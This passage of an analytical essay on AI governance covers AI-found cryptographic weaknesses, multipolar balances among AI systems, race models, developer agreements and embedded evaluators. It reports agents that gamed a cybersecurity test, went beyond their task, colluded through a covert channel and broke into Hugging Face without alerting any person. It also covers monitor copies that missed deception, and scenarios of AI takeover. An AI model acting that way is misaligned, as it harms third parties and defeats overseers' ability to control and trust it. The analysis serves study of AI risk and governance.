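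The companies themselves thought the work was far from done. On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). A small hospital is unlikely to be among a laboratory's first partners, and whoever at the company chooses those partners decides which defenders get a head start.

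OpenAI used a variant of the method a few days later. It announced that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, although the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. This gives far more people a useful model than Anthropic's approach did, but it depends on safeguards that reliably separate permitted uses from restricted ones.

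Early access is much less promising for dangers that have no patch. A company could show a new method of political persuasion to election officials six months before anyone else had it, and the officials might still not know how to protect voters.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Restraint became harder when AI models began to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. RSA, one of the oldest methods still in wide use, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers, while elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different problem about points on a curve. A programmer can patch a faulty program, but if the mathematical problem behind a method turns out to be easier than people thought, everyone who relies on that method has to switch to another.

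Anthropic published its first results of this kind in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them could help cryptographers without exposing anyone to attack.

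The companies handled the later findings differently, because these did affect cryptography in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly informed the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

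The public learned of this in a confusing order. On November 30, Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new "post-quantum" standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that these papers reported theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, but none serious enough to stop people using them. The secret findings were unrelated and concerned older methods. The companies said the post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses found in those methods.

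Two days later, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other government offices acknowledged that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but said these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). British officials then confirmed that the undisclosed discovery existed and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

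None of them named the affected algorithms. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes how experts tried to work out more details. One inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

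An attack can count as breaking a curve and still be far too slow to use. The best general attack on a 256-bit curve takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps per second about 11 trillion years. A new method that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a major discovery, and many cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same computer would still need 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps it would need two weeks. Nobody outside the small group that knows the findings can tell where on this scale they fall. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

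#### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had gone further in private. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. It also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it to crack encryption.

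On December 8 the NSA disputed these reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two news organisations had described a request, but they relied on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot tell how firm the request was. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and defended continued testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

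A pause would reduce the amount of dangerous material available to steal, but it would also delay the discovery of weaknesses that someone else may already be exploiting. Confining the work to a small, well-guarded team is a reasonable compromise if the team can still warn defenders, but it gives the NSA a great deal of influence. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses and had kept them secret to use them. There is no public evidence that it had, but a company that informs only its own government may give that government an advantage over all others.

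#### Restraint and the length of the lead

The companies' behaviour is encouraging evidence that competitors can keep a dangerous discovery secret and report it quickly. VandeHei says discussions with the administration had gone on since the summer without becoming public. But restraint was fairly easy in this case, because both companies rely on the same cryptography as everyone else and neither could have sold an attack on it. They gave up publicity and perhaps some research, while a project that had to withhold its best product would also give up revenue.

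Secrecy also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, as investors tried to interpret the warnings. An official felt the need to tell people not to hoard food. Soghoian worries more that organisations will panic and replace their encryption without the years of planning and testing this needs, and shut down important systems by mistake.

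The case also shows how short a lead can be. Anthropic and OpenAI made such discoveries independently within what they call "recent months", and VandeHei reports that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent. The companies are withholding the dates, so outsiders can't calculate the interval between the discoveries, but it was shorter than the time needed to build a defence. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years and have now brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, so both had the findings before either had finished protecting itself.

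If the second company to find a weakness had been hostile, the first company's discretion would not have stopped it. Switching to new encryption also will not protect messages that adversaries copied before the switch. The NSA warns, in the announcement that Tsai quotes, that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means.

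## Keeping several AI systems in balance

Sharing access keeps other people from falling too far behind the leader. A more ambitious idea is to have several very capable AI systems restrain each other. If they are about equally strong and have different goals, any system that tries to take over has to defeat all the others, and each of them has a reason to stop it.

Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), a lecture about software that could redesign itself, contains an early version of this idea. When an audience member asked about malicious changes to such a system's goals, Omohundro proposed a large community of AIs and people living under a common constitution. People would probably be too slow to monitor the AIs, he said, but AIs could monitor each other. Each would want to follow the rules and have an interest in stopping anyone who broke them. He added that thinking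 about this had only just begun.

Omohundro expected self-improving AIs to come close to being rational agents, which choose the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent follows rules only if breaking them has lower expected utility. Suppose an AI values its present position at 1, world domination at 100 and being shut down after a failed attempt at 0. It should attempt domination whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent. If it values domination at only 1.25, the chance would have to be above 80 percent. Whether other AIs can deter it therefore depends on how much more it values domination than its present position, which its developers may not know.

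Christiano expects wartime coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions remain, and such a coalition might be able to resist a leader. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues at greater length that AIs only slightly weaker than the leader may be able to fight it off, and that the leader may not know about rivals that develop in secret. An AI with several goals might also find that seeking world power is not the best way to serve them.

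Wu thinks competition among AIs would be safer for people than rule by a single AI, even if none of the AIs cared about people. One AI might protect people because their extinction would benefit a rival more than itself. The AIs might also be too busy fighting each other to attack people, which could give people time to recover some strength. Wu quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and the fisherman profits.

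### What a balance depends on

A balance of this kind requires systems with similar capability and independent aims. They must also be willing to report or resist an attempt at domination, and defence must not be much harder than attack. A rough formula shows how these conditions interact. Let *h* be the leader's share of the world's AI hardware, and *c* its capability as a multiple of everyone else's. Let *r* be the fraction of the others' strength that actually resists, and *d* the amount of attacking strength that one unit of defending strength can hold off. The others are safe if

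*h* × *c* < (1 − *h*) × *r* × *d*

In the earlier example, a leader with 20 percent of the hardware needed four times the others' capability, assuming that they all resisted and that defence was as easy as attack. If only half of them resist, the leader needs twice their capability. If defence also takes twice as much strength as attack, the leader can match them without any advantage in capability.

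Equality between projects is hardest to preserve during a fast takeoff, when a short lead can become a large gap in capability. Projects that seem evenly matched could be badly mismatched a few months later.

Wu is optimistic about defence. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. Wu argues that rivals can make the same discovery during such a delay, and that they need only enough technology to counter the leader, which usually takes less time than developing the means to dominate. Wu gives no measurements for this claim, and the nuclear example offers only limited support. During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union relied largely on its existing army, not on a quick countermeasure. Defence may also be much slower against biological weapons than against software flaws.

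### Shared faults and private bargains

AIs from different companies may be less independent than they look. Their developers train them on much of the same text, reward them for similar tasks and hire from the same small group of researchers. Wu observes that selection during training might reinforce a goal of staying switched on in many different systems. Wu treats this similarity as a reason to expect a stalemate between equals, but it would also give the systems a shared interest in opposing anyone who might want to switch them off.

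Shared faults can remove most of the safety gained by using several AIs. Suppose that each of five AIs has a 10 percent chance of failing to report a takeover attempt. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 5 percent chance that a flaw common to their training makes all of them fail, the risk is at least 1 in 20, and adding a sixth AI with the same flaw would not lower that minimum.

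Having more systems also leaves less human attention for each one. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AIs if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each. A thousand safety researchers would provide a hundred people for each of ten systems, but only ten for each of a hundred.

Even AIs with different aims might prefer a bargain to a fight. Suppose two of them are equally strong, and a war between them would destroy 40 percent of the world's resources. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60 percent, so each would get 30 percent on average by fighting. Each would get 50 percent if they divided everything equally instead. People benefit from the AIs' rivalry only while it lasts, and they get nothing from this deal unless one of the AIs cares about them or they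 still have something to bargain with.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a more extreme possibility in a comment on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how people might lose control of AI. AIs might merge, combining their goals into one and becoming copies of each other. They would then avoid the coordination problems that human organisations face, so companies run by merged AIs could be much more efficient. Some countries might forbid such mergers, but others might allow them in order to gain an advantage, until one AI ran a whole economy and could turn on everyone else. Christiano agreed that this could make matters worse, but he did not think it changed the broad outline of the problem.

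Two AIs would find it difficult to merge if neither could verify the other's goals, or if each suspected the other would cheat once they had combined their resources. The same distrust would make more limited agreements harder to keep. But people could not safely rely on this distrust, since AIs might be better than we are at inspecting each other's code.

A project could appoint some AIs to police the rest, but the policing AIs then pose the same problem. *What failure looks like* compares such safeguards to an immune system, and says they work only while the police understand the AIs they monitor better than those AIs understand them. If AIs become more sophisticated than people, AIs will have to do much of the policing. The training that produces these AIs may also produce some that seek influence, and an AI that seeks influence would want a policing role.

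### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, many AI agents could have reported or restrained each other, but almost none did so to protect people. OpenAI let three outside researchers study what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that include their reasoning.

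Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into this way, so many agents had an impossible task and started looking for ways to cheat.

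One agent discovered that it could create folders in a shared store of software packages, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask them for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages this way, and about 1,200 eventually took part.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these and received full marks, because OpenAI was not checking how they had obtained them. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts, so they spent the next few days trying to fool it.

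The attack grew out of this effort, because the agents hoped Hugging Face's private data would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords or access keys on the internet. Early the next morning it extracted files from the company's servers by uploading a malicious dataset, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code there. About 700 agents joined in, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

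METR had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. But the agents' messages also suggest that their main purpose was to cheat on the test.

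Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR describes another that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. No agent alerted a person, and METR found only three to six that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to contact anyone.

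The agents did enforce rules on each other. They could reserve a shared resource or veto a plan, although they sometimes ignored these conventions. When one agent asked whether to email the owner of a private dataset for access, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. This looks a little like Omohundro's constitution, except that the group was breaking OpenAI's rules while enforcing its own.

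Defence was slower than attack in this case. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, about two days after they first extracted files. The attack had mostly subsided by then, because many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running early on July 12. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that an external process shut them down.

### Counting systems when copies cooperate

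About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but nearly all of them, and perhaps every one, were copies of two OpenAI models. About 95 percent were copies of an internal research model and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. A balance of power depends on how many groups would resist each other, and by that standard the attackers were close to being one system.

Grace pointed out that copies of an AI may fail to act as one because they work for different owners. At OpenAI, agents with separate tasks began to act together without being asked. Agents about to finish passed their notes to others with more time. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own scores. They also understood each other's cryptic messages remarkably quickly, which METR thinks may be because they were the same or similar AIs doing similar work.

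A company that assigns 10,000 copies of a model to research and another 100 to watch them may therefore have created only one party. METR ran into a version of this problem when it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to review transcripts that were too long for people to read. These copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine diagnostic, and the reviewing copy did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch a reviewer lying, but could not rule it out.

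Amodei calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective", which is somewhat too strong. They overwrote each other's work and accidentally impersonated each other, and some eventually began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. One agent abandoned an experiment because the result might lower its own score. Several agents that sacrificed themselves believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a flag they were not supposed to have, so they had little to lose.

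The incident is much weaker evidence about AIs from rival developers. These agents all came from one company and shared an unusually specific goal. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. OpenAI had not asked any of them to guard against the others, so the incident does not show how agents given that job would have behaved. METR also found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, and it did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful.

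Still, a project should not assume that its agents will report each other without being told to. It could give them an easy way to contact a person, test whether they use it, and choose monitors from a different developer, but different developers' models may have similar weaknesses. Amodei says milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Losing control without a winner

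Even a lasting balance might not keep people in charge. *What failure looks like* describes two ways people could lose control without any one AI dominating the rest.

In the first, AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. A police force can measure reported crimes more easily than safety, and a company can measure profit more easily than the good it does for its customers. At first people notice the difference and choose better measures. As the system grows more complicated, they need AI to do this for them, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Eventually the police reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors rely on advisers who only make them feel that their money is having an effect. There may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

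The second begins with AIs that seek influence. Being useful is a good way to get it, so they perform well in training and behave well after release. People come to depend on them for law enforcement, government and defence. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, which disrupts others. Once people can no longer recover from a general breakdown, the AIs have less reason to cooperate and more reason to secure their position after it. They don't need a common plan, because the crisis changes the incentives for all of them at once.

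Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that the essay's emphasis might lead readers to miss that AIs would end up controlling military force. He also doubted that the intermediate stages would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the ability to do that would go on to lose nearly everything. Replying to comments, Christiano agreed that robot armies mattered in the second story and conceded that an observer might see the first story last only a short time, perhaps about a year. He focused on that period because he thought it was the last chance to change course.

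Shulman could also imagine a lasting outcome in which AIs had taken over the United States and China while humans still controlled Japan's AIs and robot army. A balance of power might hold among these states, but most people in the United States and China would have no say in it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. A company has to attract workers and customers, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive. If AI does the work and AI profits pay the taxes, much of the reason to serve people disappears.

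The change might look like prosperity. If output grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 6, workers as a group still earn as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this fall in share relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

Competition between evenly matched AIs could make people lose control faster. Suppose four shipping companies use equally good AIs. One lets its AI choose routes and suppliers without a manager's approval, and the other three lose customers until they do the same. None of the companies dominates the industry, but people no longer run it. Countries might face the same pressure to let AIs run their armies. Voters could demand limits, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the richest companies to use their money to influence politicians and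 public opinion.

People might keep much of their power by owning shares in AI companies or voting for redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off but doubt that it would keep them in control, because AIs would make more and more of the decisions about how to use the wealth. Shulman's reply to Christiano applies here too. If each person had an AI that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. That would be a considerable advantage over past workers who faced automation, but it would help only if people acted while governments still depended on them.

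Another criticism is that AI may not keep advancing throughout this process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that several gradual scenarios, including this one, combine uninterrupted technological progress with a slow loss of human power. Mass unemployment might instead cause unrest, or reduce demand so much that companies could no longer pay for new data centres. Either could stop the process early, but would also do great harm.

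A project can do little about gradual loss of control through the design of its own model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. The paper concludes that much of the work would have to come after development, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A singleton could forbid the most harmful kinds of competition, whereas several independent powers would have to agree on limits themselves.

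## Agreements among developers and the laws behind them

A project that slows down alone may only let a less careful rival finish first. If every developer reasons this way, all of them may take risks that none would take if it had no rivals. An agreement could let them slow down together, but each would need some reason to believe the others were keeping to it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from the range 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.

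The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the range μ is large, capability usually decides the race, but when it is small, almost any team can get ahead by cutting its precautions.

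Consider two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, neither of which knows how capable either team is. Suppose both start with a safety level of 0.9. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.9 to it, so it gains about 0.009. Its AI also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, so it loses about 0.005. The team therefore benefits from cutting, and the other team has the same incentive. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and both teams are worse off than if neither had cut its safety level.

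With any number of teams in this state of ignorance, the safety level settles at μ/(*en*), or at 1 if that figure is greater than 1. The paper has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
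| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually does too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

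When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so two teams with almost equal capability take almost no precautions. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, its safety level will be 0.3, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6.

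In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers now know much more about each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, and both have recently paused or delayed training, although the model implies that two such companies would hardly bother with safety. The model leaves out several things that might explain the pauses and delays, including lawsuits, employees who might resign, and accidents that do damage long before anyone wins. It also assumes that the teams race once and cannot make a deal, so it is a better guide to the direction of the pressure on developers than to the size of the risk.

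### When the leader gains by holding back

A leader sometimes has a selfish reason to slow down. In *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (2011), Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore modelled competition between states and found that the leading state may do better by developing new weapons more slowly than it could. A new type of weapon can make older types obsolete, and the leader owns most of the older ones. Followers can also copy the leader's inventions.

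The British navy followed this policy for part of the nineteenth century. In 1858 the official in charge of its ship designs advised against introducing any costly new class of warship until foreign powers made it necessary. France then launched the *Gloire*, an ironclad, and Britain answered about a year later with the larger *Warrior*. In 1906 Britain did the opposite and launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which outclassed every other battleship afloat, including dozens of Britain's own. Germany soon began building dreadnoughts too, and now had a much smaller British lead to overcome. Blanken (2017) argued in *America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'* that the American military could likewise help prevent the rise of dangerous rivals by "slow-rolling" its research.

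An AI company has a similar reason to hold back if its rivals learn a lot from each model it releases. But the British could wait because a rival needed years to build a fleet. If AI capability doubled every month, a follower that moved first might be too far ahead to catch by the time the leader responded. The incentive to hold back is therefore weakest late in a fast takeoff, when restraint would matter most. A leader that slows down to stay in front also keeps the same power relative to everyone else, even if its system is less likely to cause an accident.

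### Promising to help a rival

The *OpenAI Charter* (2018) contains a more radical answer to the race to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such a system before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

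In the race model, this promise reduces the runner-up's enmity to almost zero. The leader can then take its time, because the runner-up doesn't want to overtake it. But the leader has to believe the promise, and the Charter lets OpenAI judge whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to success. The promise is a statement of principle that no competitor could enforce. In late 2026 OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google for first place, and its November proposal asked rivals to accept a common ceiling on capability, which is a different kind of cooperation from the one promised in the Charter.

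A company that kept the promise might also help create a decisive strategic advantage. If a project with 30 percent of the world's AI hardware gained the help of another with 25 percent, the two together would be stronger than everyone else combined, even without better software. Their cooperation would reduce the risk of an accident but increase the risk that they could dominate everyone else.

Mergers involve the same trade-off. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. In their model's case of complete ignorance, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent. Going from two to one ends the race, but it also removes the last competitor that could have resisted the winner. A single joint project would be much less dangerous if it had several owners who each had a veto over how it used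 its AI and who remained independent of each other.

### Limits that competitors share

Developers could instead remain separate and agree on common rules. A common standard might set requirements for testing a model or protecting its weights. A shared limit on pace would restrict how fast capability may grow, for example through a waiting period for everyone. Standards are easier to agree on because they resemble ordinary product safety rules, but a company can meet them all and still build as fast as it can.

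The race model gives an idea of how tempting it would be to break such an agreement. In the example with two ignorant teams, each has an expected value of 0.25, since there is an even chance of avoiding disaster and then an even chance of winning. If both kept a promise of complete safety, each would have an expected value of 0.5. A team that secretly lowered its safety level to about 0.8 would win 68 percent of the time and raise its expected value to about 0.54, while the honest team's would fall to 0.32.

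A team that cheats gains little in this example, so a modest penalty would deter cheating if inspectors always caught it. If they caught one case in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large. The honest team has much more at stake, so it might lower its own safety standards in self-defence if it suspected its rival of cheating. Developers who want to slow down could therefore still end up racing if they cannot check on each other.

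Many of the people building these systems want that option. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' letter that Fist and Khan describe, appeared in July and lists 1,171 signatories, fewer than Fist and Khan report. They include Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The letter describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. It asks for help developing the tools for pacing, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

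John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. A company that would gladly slow down if others did will keep racing as long as it thinks the others are unwilling. Unlike the information about capability in the race model, this kind of information is likely to help, because it gives rivals reason to think that enmity is lower than they feared. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing the arrangements before the government got involved.

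Amodei proposed three steps in September. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not insist on this order. Anthropic could take the first step without other companies and committed to doing so. He expected some forms of coordination between companies to need government support because they are legally difficult.

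*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market of 30 trillion dollars. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, because a leader can benefit from a slower race even if its fears are genuine, as the British navy did. It is a weaker argument against the rules themselves, since a government could set the limits and rely on companies only for information about their models. The government would then need a way to verify that information.

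### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei calls placing them there the key step in verifying any promise about the pace of AI development, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious dangers may arise during internal deployment. Much of the risk also depends on how the company uses the model, including whether its monitors cover every copy and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo Research maintains that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development and that tests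 of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research has an interest in the conclusion because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack did take place during internal testing.

Anthropic put the idea into practice in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. It quotes Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

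Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive findings from what it publishes, and it used this right extensively in METR's November assessment of how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any conclusion depended heavily on the redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

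Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. He also doubts its independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that many METR employees would have to step aside if they were accountants auditing Anthropic. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but they could meet those criteria and still be close friends of the people they assess.

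Gyges wrote a month before the October announcement, but his point about authority still holds. A bank supervisor can call on a regulator with the power to restrict the bank's business. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic can ask it to leave. Still, expelling the evaluators just before a major training run would send a clear signal to the company's rivals and to the government. Six well-informed people inside a developer are a much better source than its press releases for finding out whether it is keeping a promise, but they have little power to make it do so.

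Evaluators who worked in several companies would also learn how close the competitors were to each other. The race model is a reason for them to report whether each company is keeping the agreement but reveal no more about its capability than necessary. That would justify some of Anthropic's redactions. But if the agreement limits capability or its growth, a report on compliance will inevitably reveal something about capability.

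### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the Accord asks companies to establish when they train and deploy frontier models:

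1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that it does not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

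The layers address a weakness, because a manager who wants to release a model has reason to ignore bad news about it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that had received those warnings directly might have acted on them.

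None of the layers limits how capable a model may be or how soon a company may train the next one. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so the Accord could eventually lead to such limits. It creates no legal duties for now, though it mentions that laws might one day make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei described it as only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

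The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

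Shared alerts could still be valuable. If one company's agents find a way out of a test environment, a quick warning lets the others fix the same flaw. Sending the warning causes the company some embarrassment but gives away little of its lead, which is probably why companies are more willing to promise alerts than to promise to slow down.

### Antitrust law

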